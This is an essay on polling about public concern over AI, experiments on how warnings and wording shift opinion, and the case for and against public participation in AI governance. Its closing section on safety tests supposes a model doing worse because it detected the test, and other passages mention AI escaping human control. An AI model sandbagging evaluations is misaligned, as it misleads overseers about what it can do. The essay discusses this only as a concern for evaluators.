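Surveys show that Americans have become warier of AI. Since 2021 Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. By June 2026 the shares were 52% and 9%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

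| Year | More excited | More concerned | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but the answers in December 2022, under the new wording, were almost the same as in 2021, so the change in wording can't explain the jump that followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction risk came out the next spring. The series can't show how much of the new concern came from those warnings and how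 much came from ChatGPT.

Among adults under 30, concern about AI has kept rising, and the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25% to 11%. Jobs are probably part of the reason. The share of this group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain their wariness. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that people under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the same survey, 63% of all adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

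### Experts and other countries

People who work on AI feel very differently about it from the general public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts surveyed between August and October 2024.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
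| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The public and the experts differ widely in their expectations and feelings about AI but largely agree on rules. Most of the experts also fear that regulation will be too weak, so the upper rows of the table don't prove that the public would relax if it knew more. Although the public is generally gloomier, only 33% of it expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts.

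Expert opinion also depends on who counts as an expert. McClain and colleagues invited authors and presenters from 21 conferences, some of them on ethics and policy, and could not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. Of the men who replied, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. A sample with more women would have shown a smaller gap between experts and the public.

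Americans seem to have worried less about the early internet than they do about AI, which is some evidence against the claim, sometimes made by technologists, that people fear every new invention. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that in 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% said they liked having access to so much information, and Pew saw no comparable worry. Yam cautions that the two cases are quite different, partly because people chose to go online, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Experts misjudge how familiar the technology is. Nearly 80% of them thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of Americans said that they did.

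Americans are among the most worried about AI of the 25 publics surveyed in 2025 for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Across those countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. No country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited, so people in the less worried countries are mostly ambivalent rather than enthusiastic. Older people were more worried than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, a pattern that has nearly disappeared in the United States.

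### Extinction headlines and present harms

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other events that influence opinion. The best-known ones on AI test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, as critics of those harms often claim. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made this claim in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

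Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read nothing. Each of the other groups read five headlines with their opening lines, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

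Participants then rated several outcomes. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with severity, so the later experiments asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, which are modest shifts. Their effect on views of present harms was inconsistent:

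- In the first experiment, AI's rated capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 on a five-point scale, the opposite of distraction.
- In the second, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, and their rated likelihood rose by 0.36. Neither result was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, though the fall in impact came very close.
- In the third and largest, impact rose by 0.11 and likelihood by 0.07, both indistinguishable from zero.

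The fall of 0.42 is the only result we would expect if warnings about extinction distracted people from present harms, and it did not recur among 4,800 new people. Participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

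These experiments are good evidence of how a headline affects readers' thinking in the minutes after they read it. But survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey of newspaper readers cannot settle whether the 2023 Senate forums spent too long on extinction, because that is a question about how senators should use their time.

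Hoes and Gilardi published regression estimates only for the extinction headlines, so their article is a better guide to the effect of frightening news than of hopeful news.

### Human-like language and a "Doomsday" text

Other critics object mainly to the vocabulary of messages about AI. They think words such as "thinks" and "decides" make people overestimate AI and fear it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 718 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used human-like language and half did not. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

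The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. When they pooled the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including blame for harms, fear of losing control and AI's overall impact on society, and was inconclusive on the other. Participants saw the wording in only one sitting, so years of exposure to such language might still have an effect.

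A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards they were much more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely under a real change than under none. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though this result is weaker because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The packet did not clearly change their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, even though many such warnings are about that risk.

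Another problem with public talks is that they attract people who already agree. At a Harvard event on extinction risk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed beforehand that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed. The talk may well have strengthened convictions, but there were few people left to persuade. Besides hearing messages, people can also change their opinions through organised discussion of a topic they did not choose.

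### Which messages people find compelling

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as to agree. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings most likely to get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and they say they want to mobilise people to demand regulation.

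In October 2025, a survey of 1,063 people tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, with weapons of mass destruction some way behind in third. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

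Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with what they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them. It also measured only relative appeal, so the lowest-ranked of the six themes might still persuade many people. Participants didn't have to take any action, such as signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. This makes jobs a less certain basis for a campaign than the ranking suggests.

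With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also greatly lower the theme's average. The mental-health score was lowered by a single message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. That message may describe something that happens to people, but the scores measure how well messages appeal to an audience, not whether they are true. The message's low score is therefore no evidence that chatbots are safe for people with mental illness, and the last-place ranking of existential risk is no evidence about the chance of extinction.

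The results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also took present harms more seriously. A text about extinction can therefore worsen someone's opinion of AI and still be a poor way to get them to write to Congress.

### Concern, salience and support for a policy

Concern, salience and support are easy to confuse. Concern is how much an issue worries people, salience is how high they rank it among other issues, and support is whether they favour a particular measure. A politician can safely ignore a large majority that is concerned about an issue but votes based on other issues.

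Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% of the American adults surveyed favoured a pause or slowdown to allow closer checks on each new model. Just Capital, which advises companies on public expectations, surveyed 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026. The result is 20 points higher than the share who told Pew two months earlier that they were mainly concerned about AI. The samples differ, and Just Capital's was not random, but a gap that large suggests that many people who aren't especially worried would still like more checks.

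Daily AI users supported the proposed pause in development more than the average respondent did, with 78% in favour and 49% strongly in favour. They were also more likely to expect a pause to cause serious problems. For example, 40% of them thought an economic downturn would be a major problem, against 26% of all respondents. As a group, they don't fit the label "optimist" or "pessimist".

Supporters' reasons also differed from what the message test would suggest. When Just Capital asked what a pause should address, 21% named privacy and security, 20% named safety and loss of control, and only 10% named jobs. Another 23% had no specific concern.

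The 72% figure has other weaknesses. The question gave respondents an attractive reason to support the measure, and it combined pausing with slowing, although Amodei, for one, rejects a pause and argues for slowing down. Respondents also disagreed about who should oversee AI safety. The most popular choice, a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, got only 23%, and 20% weren't sure. A campaign could truthfully report that most Americans want to slow AI down and still find no majority for any particular way of doing it.

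Fewer people treat AI as a priority than express concern or support, though estimates depend on the question. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that a year later, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The later poll asked about the future, when a fast-moving technology naturally seems more important. Americans preparing to vote in November 2026 put living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Yet 72% of respondents in another poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so AI can matter a good deal locally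 without deciding a national election.

As AI becomes a more prominent issue, the parties may divide voters over it. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Choosing a frame honestly

Everyone who communicates about AI has to use a frame, a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some features and leaves out others. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Fewer people chose surgery when the researchers gave the share of patients who died than when they gave the equivalent share who survived. A doctor has to present the figures in some form, so looking for the one that patients understand best is not wrong in itself.

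Sunstein, a critic of the strong precautionary principle, considers influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. By this standard, a doctor who cares only about a smoker's lungs can point out how much cigarettes cost without being manipulative, because the claim is true, the smoker can check it, and quitting does save the money.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' advice is harder to defend. They recommend vivid stories of harms that have happened, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They have just explained that such stories lead people to think the harm is more common than it may be, so a campaigner who follows this advice knowingly benefits from that error. A rare harm can still justify a rule, and a grieving family has every right to be heard. But the campaigner could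 tell the same story and add how often such deaths occur, or that nobody knows. If the story stops persuading people once they have that information, it was persuading them because they overestimated how common the harm is.

Recruiting people through one worry to address another is also risky. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, and hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for measures that reduce AI's risks more broadly. But parents who join a campaign over chatbots may be content with age checks, which would do nothing about a system that escapes human control. They might also feel used when they learn what the organisers feared most. A campaign can avoid this by stating all its aims and leading with the one its audience shares. Communicators who could not explain to their audience why they chose a frame should probably use a different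 one.

The same standard applies to optimists. A patient whose life AI may one day save is as vivid an example as a child harmed by a chatbot, and the claim "AI will cure cancer" leaves out how soon that might happen, how likely it is, and what the risks are. Executives who sell AI have an additional reason to disclose what they stand to gain.

### Balance and equal time

One remedy is to give people the arguments on both sides. The experiments are a reason to do so, because if one packet of articles can worsen people's view of AI in a single sitting, their opinion depends partly on who reaches them first. Hearing each side's replies lets people judge which claims withstand criticism. It also leaves value judgements, such as how much risk a faster cure is worth, to the people who will live with the result.

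However, giving two sides equal coverage can mislead readers when the evidence favors one of them. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined American newspaper articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists had by then largely agreed that people were responsible. Although each article looked fair, the coverage as a whole misinformed readers about the state of the science.

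For AI, the risk of false balance depends on the claim. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of extinction that presenting several views is accurate, but there is no need to find someone to dispute that some hiring software has discriminated against women. Balance therefore works better when it is judged separately for each claim rather than by camp, especially since a two-sided debate has to leave out at least one camp.

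Dividing time in proportion to expert opinion would not solve the problem either. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Splitting an hour evenly between catastrophe and safety would make them sound equally likely. But spending only 5% of the hour, or three minutes, on catastrophe would neglect a possibility that may determine the decision, since a 5% chance of such an outcome can be reason enough to wait. An honest presenter can give the danger as much time as the decision requires, while saying clearly how likely experts think it is and how much they disagree.

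## Arguments for and against opening the debate beyond technologists

An honest account of the risks still leaves open who should decide what to do about them. A few companies now make most decisions about frontier AI, with some government supervision. Many people want to "democratize" AI, and *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things they mean by it: more people using AI, more people building it, wider sharing of its profits, and more people taking part in governing it. These goals can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights lets everyone use it, but also makes an irreversible choice that the public might have rejected. Arguments for public participation are mostly about the fourth goal, governance.

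In 1989 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, sorted the reasons for public participation into three kinds, which Webler and Tuler (1998) define in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*. Normative reasons concern right and wrong, for example the belief that a democracy should involve everyone a decision affects. Substantive reasons concern knowledge, because lay people may know things that scientists miss. Instrumental reasons concern some other goal, as when an agency involves the public to avoid expensive lawsuits. Opponents of participation also have reasons of all three kinds.

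Each kind of argument for public participation supports inviting different people. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits should invite the people most likely to sue, and one that lacks local knowledge should invite those who have it. Either agency could achieve its aim without including everyone who has a right to be heard.

### People who bear the consequences

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that affect their lives or put them at risk.
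2. Decisions about transformative AI affect nearly everyone.
3. So nearly everyone has a claim to a say in them.

Transformative AI would, by definition, affect nearly everyone. The claim that people should have a say in what affects them is harder to defend. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Justinian's code of Roman law, which held that what touches all must have the approval of all.

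The philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle further than most, and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that neighbours have reason to govern themselves together because they usually deal with each other more often, on more matters, and with deeper and more certain effects than people who live far apart. Distance is only a rough guide to these dealings, and decisions in one country now regularly affect people in others, so Goodin sees no good reason for the right to vote to stop at the border.

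In 1974, Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available rule for deciding whom to include, but he immediately saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should take part in US elections because the results affect them so much.

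A vote may also fail to protect the people who most need protection. Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority such as the Navajo can vote and still lose every time. *Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders, just as we let people run their own lives but not injure others. On this view, a company that endangers foreigners should stop, whether or not it consults them.

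These objections are strong against giving everyone an equal vote on everything, but Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds of influence, such as the right to speak at a public meeting, representation by a union, and laws that make decision-makers review the effects on other people. The claim to some influence is strongest when people can't escape the risk, as in a global catastrophe, and weaker when they have alternatives, as a rejected suitor does.

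The principle applies to benefits too. The Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on HIV treatment and care in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell sharply. Infant and maternal mortality rose over the same period, and some people blame the foundation's high pay, which may have drawn doctors and nurses away from primary care. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, contributors to Fung and Gray's book, think the people of Botswana should have had influence over the programme even if it had done no harm, because it is disrespectful to decide for other adults what is good for them. A similar objection applies to AI companies that promise to cure everyone's diseases.

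### Who is an expert on acceptable risk

1. How much risk to accept, and what sort of future to want, are value judgements.
2. Technical skill gives nobody special authority over value judgements.
3. So technologists have no special authority to decide how much risk from AI to accept or what sort of future to build.

Most people think about medicine this way. A surgeon knows the odds that an operation will succeed, but the patient decides whether those odds are good enough.

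To apply the argument to AI, one has to separate the technical part of a question from the evaluative part, which is often hard to do. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer as measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per miner. Both figures were correct, and a miner would have had good reason to prefer the second. An AI company that reports harmful answers per million conversations makes a similar choice of measure, because that rate can fall while the number of people harmed rises.

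One response is to try harder to separate facts from values and leave the facts to scientists. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), contrasts this with the view of Harvey Brooks, who thought such disputes "inherently value-laden" and wanted experts and generalists to work through them together. Brooks suggested lay juries or citizens' commissions, but only for selected issues that experts could not settle. If Brooks is right, lay people need to work with experts while the experts are still choosing what to measure.

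The conclusion that technologists have no special authority also leaves open who should have authority instead. An operation has one patient, but a society has millions of people who disagree and need a procedure for settling the matter. When scientists disagreed about genetic research in 1976, the city manager of Cambridge, Massachusetts, chose a board of residents for this purpose, but an elected legislature could also serve it.

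### What outsiders notice

1. People with different experience notice facts and problems that specialists miss.
2. Technologists share much of their training and experience.
3. So decisions about AI will be better if other people help to make them.

The best evidence for this argument comes from particular cases. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, radioactive rain fell on the hills of northwest England, and scientists had to predict how it would affect the sheep. Schmid (2016) recounts Brian Wynne's finding that the local farmers made more relevant and accurate predictions than the scientists. The farmers knew how sheep graze and remembered earlier incidents at the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) gives a similar example from the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington state, where a broadly based working group asked for different analyses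 of the land depending on whether anyone would farm it later.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a more general argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013), drawing on two mathematical results associated with the social scientist Scott Page. The first is about averaging guesses:

(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses

The variance measures how widely the guesses spread around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 18. Their average is 12, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 64, which average 28. Subtracting the variance, 24, gives the crowd's squared error of 4. The crowd does better than its typical member because high and low guesses partly cancel out. But a single specialist who guesses 11 does better than the crowd, and if everyone has read the same misleading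 headline, their errors fall on the same side and don't cancel.

The second result, which Page proved with Lu Hong in 2004, is that under certain conditions a random group of problem-solvers will outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, whereas someone in a mixed group can find an improvement. The two most important conditions are that for any imperfect solution the group reaches, someone in the pool can improve it, and that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumptions, so we can learn little from the theorem about real groups.

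Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A hundred lay people might all miss the statistical flaw in a safety test, and people discussing the future of work want different things. Landemore answers such objections by arguing that nobody knows in advance which problems politics will raise, or whose perspective will help to solve them, so it is safest to include everyone. That is a good reason for a parliament to be inclusive, but a weaker one for a panel on a single subject, because the organisers can often work out who knows something useful. The farmers helped because they knew about sheep, and three hundred randomly chosen Londoners would have been much less useful.

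### Money and careers

1. People judge less reliably when their money or careers depend on the answer.
2. Technologists' money and careers depend on AI.
3. So people who do not have that stake should check their judgement.

Technologists clearly have a large financial stake in AI, especially since Anthropic's share offering, but it is harder to predict how that stake affects their judgement. More than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government for a way to slow their own industry down. This appears to go against their financial interests, but a slowdown could also protect the lead of a company already ahead.

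People who aren't technologists have their own stakes in the debate. An illustrator may fear for her income, and a man with a degenerative disease may want a cure at almost any risk to other people. Outsiders also trust whichever experts support their side. Fiorino describes how Dorothy Nelkin found this in two disputes, over a nuclear power station in New York state and a new runway at Boston's airport.

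Of the five arguments, this one is the weakest case for participation by ordinary citizens, because an independent evaluator with the right training would fully satisfy it without public involvement. It also supports disclosing financial interests and including people with different interests so that no single interest dominates.

### Trust, and whether people want a say

1. People accept decisions more readily, and for longer, when they have helped to make them.
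2. Rules for AI will need public acceptance for many years.
3. So the public should help to make them.

Fiorino cites some evidence from studies of hazardous waste facilities that participation can lead to acceptance. A survey in five Massachusetts towns found that offers of compensation had almost no effect on people's willingness to accept a waste facility nearby. The most effective proposal allowed local officials and citizens to carry out regular safety inspections. A survey in Wyoming also found compensation less persuasive than good information and a chance to take part in the decision. Another study found that a community safety board helped win acceptance if it had substantial authority.

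These studies mostly measured people's views of proposed facilities, so they don't show that acceptance lasts. The inspectors and the safety board also had some power over the facility, so the studies give little reason to expect the same effect from a meeting where residents only express their views. Participation can also make a dispute worse. Fiorino reports Robert Reich's warning that public deliberation may create controversy by making people face painful choices.

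An instrumental argument for participation could also serve a company that wants trust it doesn't deserve. Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, proposes judging participation by social goals, which matter beyond any one party's interests. By that standard, a process that only reassured people living near a leaking waste dump would fail.

Public participation also depends on people wanting to take part. In Pew's 2024 survey of the public and AI experts, 55% of American adults and 57% of experts said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. But someone who wants to switch off an AI feature on a phone may not want to spend four weekends discussing AI policy. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans would rather leave politics to other people, provided those people weren't self-serving.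 Michael Neblo and colleagues tested this in 2010, partly by inviting people to discuss policy with their member of Congress. They found widespread willingness to deliberate, especially among people less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. Willingness to talk to a member of Congress is indirect evidence that people would join panels on AI.

The five arguments, then, recommend quite different arrangements:

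| Argument | Kind of reason | Who should take part | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing the consequences | Normative | Affected people or their representatives | Influence on the decision |
| No special authority over values | Normative | A cross-section of society | Expert information and time |
| Missed knowledge | Substantive | People with relevant experience | A part in framing the problem |
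| Money and careers | Substantive | People without the same stake | Access and independence |
| Trust | Instrumental | People whose opposition could undo the decision | Visible influence |

### Ignorance and rule by the knowledgeable

Most people know very little about how AI works. The philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) turns ignorance of this kind into an argument against giving everyone equal power:

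1. People have a right not to have incompetent or careless decision-makers impose high-stakes decisions on them.
2. Most citizens are ignorant or careless about most political questions.
3. So it may be wrong to give them equal power over such decisions.

Brennan compares the electorate to a jury that ignores the evidence or doesn't understand it. A defendant would have good reason to reject that jury's verdict, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against ignorant voters. The alternative is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which could give extra votes, for example, to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. This normative argument starts from the same concern as Goodin's, the interests of the people a decision affects.

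One reply is that citizens have little reason to learn about a subject when a single vote almost never decides an election. Someone on a panel of 50 has far more influence, several days to study the subject, and experts to question. Brennan is sceptical of this too, citing research in which discussion made people more extreme or more stubborn. Whether deliberation improves judgement therefore depends on how the organisers run it.

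Epistocracy also requires identifying the knowledgeable, which is unusually difficult on questions about AI because a person who can train a language model may know nothing about labour markets or viruses. Experts disagree too, as the gap between men and women in Pew's survey showed, so an expert council's conclusions would depend on who its members were. David Estlund, another philosopher of democracy, argues that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

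Brennan's objection is about power, so it hardly applies to a panel that only gives advice, since ministers can ignore bad advice. But it grows stronger as the panel gains authority. This creates a difficulty for supporters of participation, because the objection that consultation has no real influence on decisions pushes them to demand more authority for the panel.

### Himmelreich's case for better institutions

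A different objection accepts democracy and denies that it requires more participation. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take a larger part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He has five objections:

- The demand has weak grounds, because AI does not create the conditions that require democratic legitimation.
- It is redundant, because governance structures already exist.
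- Participation consumes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the demand.

Himmelreich would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the three conditions that could justify the burdens of participation: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a system of cooperation. The first objection, from Himmelreich, is that AI itself meets none of them. When a court uses software to help decide who goes to prison, for instance, the coercion comes from the court, so citizens who object should seek control over the court rather than over the software company's design meetings.

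Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of the hospitals, banks and courts that use it. This sense of coercion is so broad that it also covers electricity, yet few people demand a say in the design of electrical equipment. Their reply about pervasive effects is better. Himmelreich attributes those effects to the society around the software, but designers build value judgements into a system, such as what counts as a "fair" decision, and the system applies them to everyone it assesses.

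The objection that volunteer panels are redundant is harder to answer. Legislatures, regulators and courts already have the authority to govern AI, and voters can remove the people who run at least some of these institutions. A volunteer panel has no such authority, and its members are not accountable to anyone.

Still, elections are a crude way to express a view on AI. A single vote covers everything from taxes to abortion, and few voters choose mainly on AI. Companies often release a system before a legislature has discussed it, and people in other countries can't vote for the legislature that matters most. Himmelreich could fairly answer that these are reasons to reform legislatures and agencies, but a citizens' panel that advises a legislature is one possible reform. The objection is strongest against calls to involve the public in every design decision, and much weaker against asking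 citizens about a few large questions that elected politicians haven't settled.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments for scepticism about democratizing AI that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what the term means and whether democratizing AI is desirable.

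### Speed, secrecy and organised interests

A citizens' assembly may need months to prepare and weeks to meet, and a company may replace the model under discussion before the assembly finishes. The National Academies add that wider deliberation costs money and can help people who benefit from delay. Emergency responses, such as stopping a swarm of agents from attacking a hospital's computers, should not wait for a citizens' panel.

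But the public can take part before a decision has to be made. The National Academies suggest that routine decisions may need little participation if the routines came out of proper deliberation. Citizens could help decide in advance what level of danger should stop a release, and engineers could then apply the rule overnight. People's views about acceptable risk probably change more slowly than the models do. Deciding in advance works less well for questions nobody foresaw, and AI has already raised quite a few of those.

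Secrecy is a more limited problem. Evaluators should not tell a public meeting exactly how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and companies have good reasons to hide weaknesses in their security. Most value judgements don't require such details. When they do, there is a precedent in American grand juries, where ordinary citizens hear evidence in secret. The larger difficulty is that a company can use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing information. A panel can't judge whether an unreleased model's risks are acceptable if it doesn't know what the model can do.

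Organised interests can dominate almost any open process. Fiorino, reviewing two decades of participation in American environmental policy, found that it favoured groups with information, money and professional staff. Agencies gave real influence reluctantly, and mostly to groups that could obstruct decisions later. An open hearing on AI would probably attract lobbyists, campaigners and people with strong opinions. Selecting participants at random avoids much of this problem, although whoever chooses the question and the speakers can still steer the result.

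Organised groups also help by raising questions that a random sample of citizens may not think of and will have little time to investigate. An essay published by Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, argues that journalists and activists can widen a debate that has narrowed to safety and global competition, for example by asking who pays for the research and who owns the data.

### Consultation as decoration

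The opposite worry is that participation changes nothing. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, arranged kinds of participation on a ladder. On the bottom rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a plan. On the middle rungs, they consult people but need not act on what they hear, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only on the top rungs.

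AI companies have an interest in the middle rungs, where they can gain goodwill while giving up little. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that the wider access the industry calls "democratization" achieves only part of the democratic ideal, which also requires a fair collective procedure for deciding public questions. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that current experiments stay too close to the companies' interests and may lead the public to pay for private market research. Researchers call the worst cases "participation-washing".

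Maas and Moreno Inglés accept much of this criticism, and agree with Himmelreich that participation is expensive and that more of it isn't always better. They are concerned with who controls the terms of participation. The subjects of a benevolent dictator have no guarantee that he will keep treating them well. Likewise, a company that consults the public voluntarily can choose whom to invite, ignore what they say, or stop consulting them. The European Union's AI Act leaves most of this discretion in place. Its recitals say that providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and that some organisations using high-risk systems "could" do so.

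They want participation to have "teeth", and propose several legal requirements:

- An independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, joins the design process and advises on whom to invite.
- Developers disclose what participants told them and show how they used it.
- Participants can contest the way developers handled their contribution.
- An independent party checks all this.

They also think real control would require being able to refuse a system altogether. They reject a fixed legal list of whom to consult because hospitals work differently, even within the same country.

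These measures would make it much easier to see whether a consultation had any uptake, meaning a traceable effect on the decision. They would not guarantee uptake, since a company could still ignore all the input and publish a careful explanation of why. Only a legislature can impose the measures, so the proposal depends on the existing institutions that Himmelreich wants to improve, and the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

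Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to explore cooperative and public ownership. They argue that consultation can't correct an imbalance caused by who owns the computers. Big technology companies were behind two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Ownership would bring control, but a cooperative developing frontier AI would need to raise similar sums and would face the same pressure to keep up with its rivals.

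### Three test questions

**Is this model's safety test valid?** Suppose a company says that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. Whether its test supports that claim depends on how closely the tasks resemble real laboratory work, and whether the model performed worse because it detected the test. These are technical questions that a public vote wouldn't help answer, so Brennan's objection is strongest here. Outsiders should evaluate the model because the company has a financial interest in the result. The argument from missed knowledge supports including a few people who wouldn't usually be chosen, such as a laboratory technician who knows where beginners go wrong.

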